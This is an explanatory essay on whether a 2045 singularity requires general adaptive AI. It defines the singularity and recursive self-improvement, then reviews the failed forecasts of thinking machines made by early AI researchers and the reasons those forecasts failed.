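# Does the singularity require general, adaptive AI? Self-improving machines, failed predictions of thinking robots, and the date 2045

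## What do "singularity", "narrow program" and "general adaptive AI" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or steer it. In most accounts, this happens because artificial intelligence (AI) becomes good enough at designing machines to speed up its own improvement. Writers have proposed dates for the singularity since the 1960s, and the best known today is 2045, from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. One sceptical reply is that 2045 is doubtful because such self-improvement would need a machine able to learn and adapt across many sorts of task, and because past predictions of human-like thinking robots were wrong. Whether this reply works depends a good deal on how its terms are defined, and several of them have more than one meaning in the literature.

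### Three senses of "singularity"

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that it is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Exponential growth never reaches such a point. A quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous, but it is finite on any given date. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. The waiting times add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2, so infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth follows dx/dt = kx, where the growth rate k is constant, while hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx², where the growth rate kx rises with x. The solution to the second equation, x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀).

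Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that only hyperbolic growth produces a singularity in the strict sense. They add that people now use the word for the outcome of any very fast AI take-off, and that in finite natural systems friction typically slows growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. So nobody in this debate has to believe that growth will be infinite.

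In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now means a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI). This mechanism does not by itself determine when the acceleration would happen.

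Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, used "singularity" mainly to mean a limit on prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge noted that John von Neumann had spoken of a singularity in the 1950s, but apparently with ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge thought the essence of the singularity was greater-than-human intelligence, without which there would only be a glut of technical riches. That intelligence could be a computer program, but he thought it might also come from large networks together with their users, from people very closely linked to computers, or from biological improvement of the human mind.

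In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. He used "singularity" to mean "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". He conceded that there is no mathematical rupture and that growth rates stay finite, but he thought the change would look like a break in history to people living through it. He also argued that human powers of abstraction are good enough for us to make meaningful statements about what lies beyond the singularity.

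These three ideas are easy to blend, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that they support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's smooth trend line past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can predict what such minds will do. That person also contradicts Good, because on Good's view progress should outpace the old trend once such minds do the research.

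This matters for the sceptical reply, which takes its mechanism from Good and its date from Kurzweil. Kurzweil's forecast rests on growth curves, so an argument that Good's intelligence explosion is far off does not by itself refute it. A flaw in those curves would also have no bearing on Good's mechanism.

### Self-improvement without a self

Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. A program that rewrites its own source code would be one example, but the definition is wider. Genewein and colleagues say that "self" is purely structural, meaning only that the process feeds back into itself. They describe several ways this can happen. AI systems can produce better code and designs for their successors, including chip designs. These systems can also produce data, such as proofs, software tools or worked solutions, which the next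 generation learns from or looks up. Groups of AI systems can divide labour, and if they put the resources saved into further specialisation, the gains may compound.

To produce a new AI model, researchers at a laboratory choose an idea, write code to test it, run the experiment, interpret the result, discard most of what they tried, and train a large model using what worked. A tool that shortens any of these steps helps to produce its own successor, which may shorten the step further. The loop includes people, budgets and data centres, and no single program contains it. Genewein and colleagues observe that weak loops of this sort already exist. Their examples include automatic searches for better neural-network layouts and AI assistance with hardware design, and many such tools do just one job.

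Specialised tools can therefore help improve AI while humans supply the judgement that connects them. The claim that self-improvement needs general AI may mean that no self-improvement loop works without it, which is false on present evidence. It may instead mean that the need for human attention would keep progress from running away unless a machine took over that judgement too. This second claim is harder to settle and more worth debating.

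Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. Software feedback has the shortest delays because it requires training new models, whereas chip production requires building new factories. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the amount of computer hardware held fixed. Its prospects depend on the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*. This is the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Fully automated research accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1, because each improvement then takes more research effort than the previous one added.

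### Breadth and adaptability

A narrow program performs well on one kind of task and cannot carry that skill to others. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are superhuman in their own domains and useless outside them. Many programs are also brittle, meaning their performance drops sharply when inputs differ slightly from those they were built or trained for. Narrowness and brittleness often occur together, but they are different faults. A pocket calculator, for example, is very narrow but hardly ever fails at arithmetic.

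"General", the opposite of "narrow", covers two properties. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can already do, and adaptability is the ability to learn an unfamiliar task from little experience.

A box of ten thousand narrow programs, with a switchboard that sends each request to the right one, could translate, play chess, read X-rays and fill in tax returns. Despite this breadth, it could not do a task that none of its programs covered until an engineer added another program. A small child can do very little, but she can learn to play a new game after seeing it two or three times.

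AIXI is a mathematical version of the child: an idealised agent that can start with no training and learn from whatever happens to it. Genewein and colleagues use it as their upper limit for machine intelligence, which they measure by average performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. No agent does better by that measure. Nobody can build AIXI, because its calculation is impossible to complete, but engineers can approximate it. Genewein and colleagues also note in passing that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is the procedure that trains a model, not the finished model. The procedure might be a capable learner even if the model it produces is closer to the box of programs.

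General adaptive AI is AI that has both breadth and adaptability. It differs slightly from human-level AI, which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, though each forecaster defines it differently. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks, whereas Good required a machine to beat the cleverest person at everything. Two forecasts can therefore give the same year for different events, so a date is of little use without the forecaster's definition.

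### How a language model learns and acts

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are hard to classify by breadth and adaptability because of how developers make them.

Developers start with a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict each fragment of an enormous body of human-written text from the fragments before it. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment a little more likely. Predicting text well requires learning grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts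 more likely. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

After that the weights normally stay fixed, so a user who corrects the model today does not change the network that answers someone else tomorrow. The model can still pick up a pattern from the text it is given and reason at length before it answers, but it keeps what it learns this way only while that text remains available.

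To turn such a model into an agent, developers wrap it in an ordinary program that gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a search engine and a place to run code. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. One common measure of agents is the time horizon, the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A one-hour horizon at 50% means that the system finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the system itself takes.

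An agent can also save notes and read them back later. Some researchers count this as continual learning in a wide sense, even though the model's weights don't change. Whether it makes the system adaptable has to be tested on tasks the system hasn't seen before. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the basic method of pretraining, fine-tuning and fixed weights will not reach human-level AGI on its own, and they list continual learning among the capabilities researchers are trying to add.

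All of this uses compute, the amount of computation available to train AI systems, run them or test new ideas. These uses compete for the same chips. Compute grows as chips improve and companies buy more of them. Better algorithms have a similar effect because they get the same performance from less computation, so researchers also speak of "effective compute", which counts all three factors. Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly gains of about 1.5 times for hardware per dollar, 2.5 times for investment and 3 times for algorithms. Their product is 11.25, which the researchers round down to tenfold a year, warning that each factor is uncertain.

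### Intelligence, sentience and a body

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain or pleasure. It is distinct from intelligent behaviour. Most people think a mouse can suffer, though it can't do algebra, and few people think a chess program that beats every human player would be hurt by losing. Having a body is distinct from both. A welding robot has a body but may have almost no intelligence, while a language model has no body.

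Writers on the singularity have not always distinguished between intelligence, consciousness and physical form. Vinge wrote of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, as if waking up and becoming intelligent were one event. Kurzweil was more careful about physical form. When he predicted a robotic revolution in The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he explained that "robotic" meant artificial intelligence in all its variations, not mainly humanoid machines. A reader who missed that explanation could easily judge his forecast by whether humanoid robots had appeared. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that a system need not be conscious to have dangerous effects, because those effects depend on what it can do, what people permit it to do and what safeguards surround it. Nor does research depend on consciousness, since an experiment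 gives the same result whether or not the system running it is conscious.

### The three-part claim

With these terms in place, the sceptical reply looks like this:

- **Premise:** Runaway machine self-improvement needs general adaptive AI.
- **Premise:** Past forecasts of human-like thinking robots failed.
- **Conclusion:** A singularity by 2045 deserves doubt.

The premise about generality is largely conceptual, since it depends on what improving AI involves. Experiments can still provide evidence, because people can set narrow programs to improve themselves and see how far they get. The premise about robots is historical, and anyone can check it against what forecasters wrote and when. The conclusion is a forecast, and people can doubt it to different degrees, whether they give 2045 a 40% chance or a 1% chance.

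The argument has a gap. Even if a runaway needs general adaptive AI, that counts against 2045 only if such AI is unlikely to arrive in time, or unlikely to set off a runaway once it does. To show this, the argument relies on the record of failed forecasts, assuming that people who were wrong about thinking robots are likely to be wrong again. The strength of that evidence depends on what the old forecasts were about and why they failed. The record is strong evidence against 2045 if they failed because nobody could make a machine adapt and that is still true, but much weaker evidence if the problem was robot bodies or computers that were too small.

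## Who predicted human-like thinking robots, and for when?

The best-known forecasts of thinking machines come from the first two decades of AI research, when some of the field's leaders expected quick success. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) looked up the original publications behind many of these forecasts. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate it, because one of the most quoted lines reads differently in context and another may be made up.

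According to *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that machines would pass his test 30% of the time by the year 2000. In this test, a person exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and has to decide whether it is a machine. The machine only has to converse convincingly, so it doesn't need a body. No machine had achieved this pass rate by 2000.

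Armstrong and colleagues also examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. The proposal's forecasts were wildly inaccurate, but Armstrong and colleagues think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. John McCarthy, who took part in the conference, said fifty years later that AI had been harder than he and his colleagues expected.

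### Simon's predictions of 1957 and 1960

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave a talk to the Operations Research Society of America that he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. There are long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon told his audience that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He put no date on that, but he did make four predictions for the next ten years:

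- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs.

Simon admitted that he was relying on only a few successful programs. One could learn to tell the letter A from O. Another, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, proved mathematical theorems. A manufacturer's computer designed small electric motors, the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and one machine played checkers fairly well. Several others could play chess at a basic level.

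The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. According to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four. In the online discussion *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Crocker (1997) objected that it was too early to declare success, because IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov and it would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds of a real championship. That objection no longer matters much, since chess programs are now stronger than any human player.

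The other three predictions are harder to score. AI systems now prove new theorems, but the date on which Simon's prediction came true depends on which theorem counts as important and how much human help one allows. He never said how many critics had to like the music, and by 1957 a competent judge had already told him that ILLIAC's compositions were aesthetically interesting. The prediction about psychology failed. Conversable Economist's version omits the last few words and ends at "qualitative statements", which would make the prediction almost empty, since a great many theories consist of those. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote more of the sentence in a chapter on Simon and explain that he regarded a program that simulated human thought as a psychological theory. He was predicting that psychologists would write their theories in a new way, and most of them never did.

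In 1998, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction. Simon replied that he regarded all four predictions as a highly successful exercise in futurology and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). That is fair if he aimed to say what computers would eventually do, but his dates were bad, and the 2045 prediction also has to be judged on its date.

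Simon made his most famous forecast in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon explained which jobs people would keep. Simon expected people to retain their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that required handling rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some problem solving, and in face-to-face services.

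This context shows that Simon was not forecasting mass unemployment, and that he expected physical work in untidy places to be among the last things worth automating. But it doesn't change his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was wrong. Comparative advantage concerns who should do which job, and it applies even when one party is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does well to leave the typing to him. Simon could therefore have believed both that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980 and that people would still have jobs. He drew this distinction himself, making the claim about capability "technologically" and the claim about jobs "economically".

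### Minsky's generation and Good's moving dates

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1961, at the age of 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any machine had done so. He wrote more firmly in 1967 that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain outside the reach of machines, and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that meant between 1992 and 1997. By then a computer could beat the best human chess player, but his prediction covered nearly every other area of intellect too.

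Good is more directly relevant to the singularity because he predicted the intelligence explosion itself. Muehlhauser collected four dates that Good gave for it over eleven years. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. His guess was conditional on someone building one within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He expected the explosion to follow, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology.

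In 1962 Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts at all. He expected a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby to cost many times more, but one with that of the baby Newton to cost only a little more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

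Simon predicted feats such as winning at chess, while Good wanted a machine that could do hardly anything at first but could learn. Good's forecast depended on adaptability from the start.

In 1965 he said that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century, and in 1970 he expected it in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. All four dates have passed. If his 1962 and 1970 predictions were for roughly the same milestone, his expected date moved sixteen years later in the eight years between them.

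### The perceptron and the newspapers

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Its sensors send signals through randomly connected "association" units to a response unit. Association units that contribute to a response gain strength, so a similar image is more likely to produce the same response. Rosenblatt (1958) told readers of the laboratory's magazine that they were about to witness the birth of a machine that could perceive, recognise and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

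His results were much more modest. He calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units in each of two groups, after training on 100 squares and 100 circles, would have a 0.92 probability of correctly classifying a shape it had seen before and 0.85 for a new one. He also conceded that this version could learn only the categories an experimenter imposed on it. Without an experimenter, it drifted towards giving the same response to everything.

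The newspapers were less careful. The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, and a paper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, announced a Frankenstein monster and a "Robot That Thinks". Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He insisted that the perceptron was primarily a model of the brain and that inventing devices for artificial intelligence was not his main aim. But he had opened his own article by promising a machine with human qualities, so he deserves some of the blame. It seems about right to divide it among Rosenblatt, his financial backers and the press, as the publisher's description of a recent history, Open Book Collective's *Perceptron*, does.

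### Did Minsky promise a human-level machine by 1978?

In November 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach reported that other researchers thought the timetable a little wishful and asked for 15 years.

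Of the early forecasts, this one comes closest to what people now mean by a failed prediction of thinking robots, because it included general intelligence, a body and runaway self-improvement, all by 1978. Writers still repeat it. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, which attacks the idea of the singularity, attributes the three-to-eight-year estimate to Minsky without mentioning any dispute.

According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the project and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach wrote about watching Shakey hurry from office to office but had never seen it do so. The team was changing computers during his visit and never gave him a demonstration. Darrach also misspelled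 the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that Shakey, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely negotiate a straight corridor.

The quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, because he denied it and the article contains so many mistakes, though he may have said something like it. He later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981. The "15 years" attributed to his colleagues is also weak evidence, since it comes from the same article. A critic of Minsky's forecasting can instead cite the 1967 statement, which he published under his own name.

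### What other researchers expected

Other researchers were more cautious than Simon, Minsky and Good. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that expected it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance, and he allowed that it might take far longer. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could read printed letters faster than a human if someone programmed it properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied that these were nice bets but asked how long he would have to wait.

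In the first survey, in 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years (the total is 101% because of rounding). Nearly three-quarters therefore expected this no earlier than 1992, whereas Life had told its readers in 1970 to expect such a machine by 1978.

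Most of the survey's respondents gave a date that was too early. The 27% were wrong, and so were the 32% who had until 2022, because no computer had matched an adult across the board by then. The largest single group, however, chose "more than 50 years" and has not been proved wrong. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, and Muehlhauser knows of no comparable survey until 2005.

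The famous forecasts are also a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Of the 65 published predictions of human-level AI that Muehlhauser examined, only five came from the earliest AI scientists, while 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers included no forecast, and he suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. If so, the published forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was.

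### The expert systems of the 1980s

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. McCarthy said in 1977 that it would need conceptual breakthroughs and might take five to 500 years, and according to a 1978 report, he gave the same range for domestic robots. When money and excitement returned in the early 1980s, they went mainly to expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists to one kind of problem. Their makers mostly sold them as narrow programs.

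One expert system, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988 DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

The AI boom of the 1980s also brought bigger promises. In 1981 Japan announced its "Fifth Generation" project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. A 1982 article in Fortune opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but the rest of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior AI scientists warned their colleagues against raising expectations too high. Muehlhauser tentatively concludes, from mixed evidence, that the boom was mostly about useful narrow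 programs. Counting it as a second failed forecast of thinking machines therefore overstates the evidence.

The collection Muehlhauser used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extended the trend in computer power until it reached their estimates for the human brain, a general method that Kurzweil later made famous. Vinge's 1993 paper also relied on progress in computer hardware. He wrote that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Popular Science gives his latest date as 2030.

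### Intelligence, bodies and sentience

The table lists the forecasts in order. "Missed" means that the event had not happened by the deadline, though it may have happened since. Whether human-level AI has since arrived depends on the definition.

| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Machines pass his test 30% of the time | 2000 | Missed |
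| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late (1997) |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Late; the year is debatable |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Too vague to date |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Most psychological theories are programs or describe programs | 1967 | Failed |
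| 1958 | Rosenblatt | A machine identifies its surroundings without human training | "About to" appear | Decades late at best |
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain, then an explosion | About 1979 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Our lifetime" | Not by his death in 2016 |
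| 1962 | Good | Machines set off explosive progress in science | 1978 | Missed |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky | Few areas of intellect remain beyond machines | A generation | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, ± 10 years | Missed |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to Life (he denied it) | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed, but not reliably his |
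| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human-level intelligence | 27% by 1992; 32% by 2022; 42% later | First two groups missed; third still open |
| 1978 | McCarthy | Domestic robots | 1983–2478 | Too wide to test |
| 1993 | Vinge | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023; 2030 at the latest | First date missed; second open |

Almost every row concerns intelligence. Specific feats, such as chess, tended to come later than predicted, and achieving them did not produce general intelligence. Every forecast of general intelligence whose date has passed was wrong, including the cautious ones. The sceptic's premise is correct for this kind of forecast.

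The record of failed predictions is much weaker for robots. Simon's prediction that machines would do "any work" must include manual work, but he thought people would keep their advantage longest in rough physical jobs. The prediction of a machine that could grease a car and have a fight comes from a quotation that Minsky denied. The remaining prediction, McCarthy's of domestic robots, can't be proved wrong before 2478. Moravec was a roboticist, but he based his two forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection on trends in computing power, not on progress in building robots.

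None of these forecasters set a date for a sentient machine, one that could feel anything. The idea of sentience came from the language around the forecasts, including headlines about Frankenstein's monster and Vinge's talk of computers that were "awake". Popular Science describes the AI in Vinge's paper as having "human-like cognition and sentience", but in the sentence it quotes, Vinge predicts only superhuman intelligence. If someone had predicted a sentient machine by 2020, there would be no agreed test for whether the prediction came true.

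## Why did the early predictions fail?

In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, AI founders McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM called for ten men to spend two months on getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a carefully chosen group to make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer.

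Armstrong and colleagues don't think the proposal was careless. The organisers divided the problem into parts and already knew that it is inefficient for a machine to try every possibility. Some of them had built working computers or programming languages. Armstrong and colleagues suggest, while admitting that this is partly guesswork, that the organisers were confident because they had often made simple models of complicated problems and then improved them, and intelligence looked like another problem of that sort.

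What the early failures imply for later forecasts depends on why the predictions failed. If the computers were too small, waiting for better ones would solve the problem, but faster computers might never correct a mistaken idea of what intelligence consists of.

### Hard for people, easy for computers

Early computers did mathematics that few people could do, so the pioneers of AI naturally assumed that these machines would soon manage what any child can do. J. Storrs Hall, in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, excuses them because nobody would have guessed that a machine able to solve differential equations lacked the power to play with toy blocks.

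The early predictions were roughly backwards about which abilities would be hard to give a machine. Moravec's paradox is that abstract reasoning takes very little computation, whereas perception and movement take an enormous amount. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, Moravec (1998) compared human abilities to a landscape, with locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction at the peaks, because survival long depended on them, and arithmetic in the lowlands. He estimated a person's general calculating ability at less than one instruction per second. Long division feels hard because brains are badly suited to it. Seeing a cup takes far more computation, but it feels effortless because we don't notice the brain doing the work.

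The *Lighthill Report* (1973), which Britain's Science Research Council commissioned from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, is good evidence for this. Lighthill wrote that even printed letters had been surprisingly difficult for computers to recognise and that handwriting seemed completely out of reach. He wrote that giving a robot the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn had proved "repellingly formidable".

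He also pointed out that a conventional control system could already land large aircraft more reliably than a human pilot. McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that this system relied on radio signals for its exact position and on a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. On a dirt strip without radio, a machine would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from roads, and watch for cows and potholes. Engineers had automated flying skills that take people years to learn, but they could not yet automate the ordinary use of sight.

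The paradox doesn't explain every failure. Proving theorems is hard for most people, and it was hard for computers too. Some experts had noticed the pattern early. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon said long numerical calculations were easy for computers, while pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually difficult. Other researchers could have corrected their estimates then.

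### Chess as a first step

According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. They thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other kinds of work. On that view, building a good chess program would solve most of the problem of building general intelligence.

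In 1982 a writer in Fortune, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, called this reasoning the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that anyone who gets a simple program to work has made a start on a useful thinking machine. Deep Blue is the clearest counterexample. It had 256 chips that only processed chess moves. Moravec calculated that an ordinary computer would have needed 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to do the same work, but Deep Blue's general-purpose power was only about a thousand MIPS. Its builders did not claim it was intelligent, and most of what made it good at chess was useless for anything else.

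SHRDLU was a similar case in language. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the program around 1970 to converse in English about blocks on an imaginary table top. It could obey an order to pick up a big red block, ask for clarification when an order was ambiguous, and answer questions about where the blocks had been earlier. Lighthill admired the work but noted that it took a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about this tiny world. Armstrong and colleagues add that labels such as "red" and "pick up" made the program seem to understand these ideas in general, when it could use them only among its blocks.

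The early researchers went wrong by assuming that difficulty would grow slowly as they moved from toy problems to realistic ones. Treating a small success as a first step can be reasonable, since today's neural networks descend from the perceptron, which was a very limited machine.

### The combinatorial explosion

Chess shows how fast difficulty can grow. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, and each leads to a position with about 35 replies. Looking ten moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means considering 35¹⁰ lines of play, about 2.8 million billion. A computer that examined a million lines a second would need about 87 years. A computer 35 times faster could search only one move further in the same time.

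This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. It also occurs when a program proves a theorem by combining axioms or makes a plan by combining actions. Lighthill named the failure to recognise its implications as the general cause of AI's disappointments. As a program stored more facts, the number of ways to combine them grew explosively, so a program with enough facts to be useful had far too many combinations to search. In theorem proving, the explosion quickly cancelled out any gain from faster computers.

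Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when people supplied a lot of detailed knowledge about the particular problem. In chess, they supplied an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by weighing many of its features. People chose the features and the weights, so Lighthill credited them with the intelligence and the computer with speed. Even then, the best programs played only as well as experienced amateurs. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

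McCarthy objected that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that they usually used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. The Dartmouth proposal supports this. But he conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics, and that faith in general problem-solving schemes, such as the General Problem Solver that Simon and Newell had helped to create, had led to published predictions that failed. Some researchers had therefore badly underestimated what it would take to control the explosion.

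Chess programs did eventually control the growth in the number of lines to search. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice of move. Deep Blue looked fourteen moves ahead on average and examined 200 million positions a second. With about 35 possible moves in each position, a full search to that depth covers 35¹⁴ lines, about 4 × 10²¹, and would take more than 600,000 years at Deep Blue's speed. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, pruning reduces the number to roughly 2 × 35⁷, or 130 billion, which would take about eleven minutes.

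McCarthy had expected master-level chess to require programs that could recognise general patterns of play. Moravec attributes the machines' success mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. The explosion in possible move sequences was therefore not an absolute barrier, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear result. A task such as tidying a kitchen has no fixed list of options like the 35 or so legal moves in a typical chess position.

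### Writing knowledge by hand

One solution was to reduce the search by giving programs more knowledge about the problem. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, which used a large store of detailed chemistry to work out the structure of chemicals from mass-spectrometer readings. The expert systems of the 1980s applied the same idea in business.

These programs were useful but brittle, because their rules covered only the situations their programmers had thought of, and the programs couldn't fill the gaps themselves. According to a 1984 Fortune article that Muehlhauser quotes, they were worse than some code-breaking programs of the Second World War at learning or finding patterns amid confusion. In the same article, Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, argued that the programming techniques were largely twenty years old and had become practical only because computing was cheaper.

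The most ambitious attempt to fill the gaps was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His staff wrote down everyday common sense as logical statements, including facts so obvious that no encyclopedia prints them. Lenat hoped that with enough of these statements, Cyc could learn the rest by reading. Over the following decades they entered millions of statements, and computers became much faster, but Cyc never became a general intelligence. One project can't prove that the approach was hopeless, but Cyc had the time and hardware that programs of the 1960s lacked, so its failure suggests that small computers were not the only problem.

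More fundamentally, people cannot state most of what they know. Shannon pointed out in 1961 that a computer can imitate any machine described exactly and in full detail, but that nobody could describe the brain this way. Armstrong and colleagues find the same problem in the Dartmouth proposal. Its writers understood ideas such as abstraction informally and could capture part of that understanding in a formal model, so they assumed they could capture all of it.

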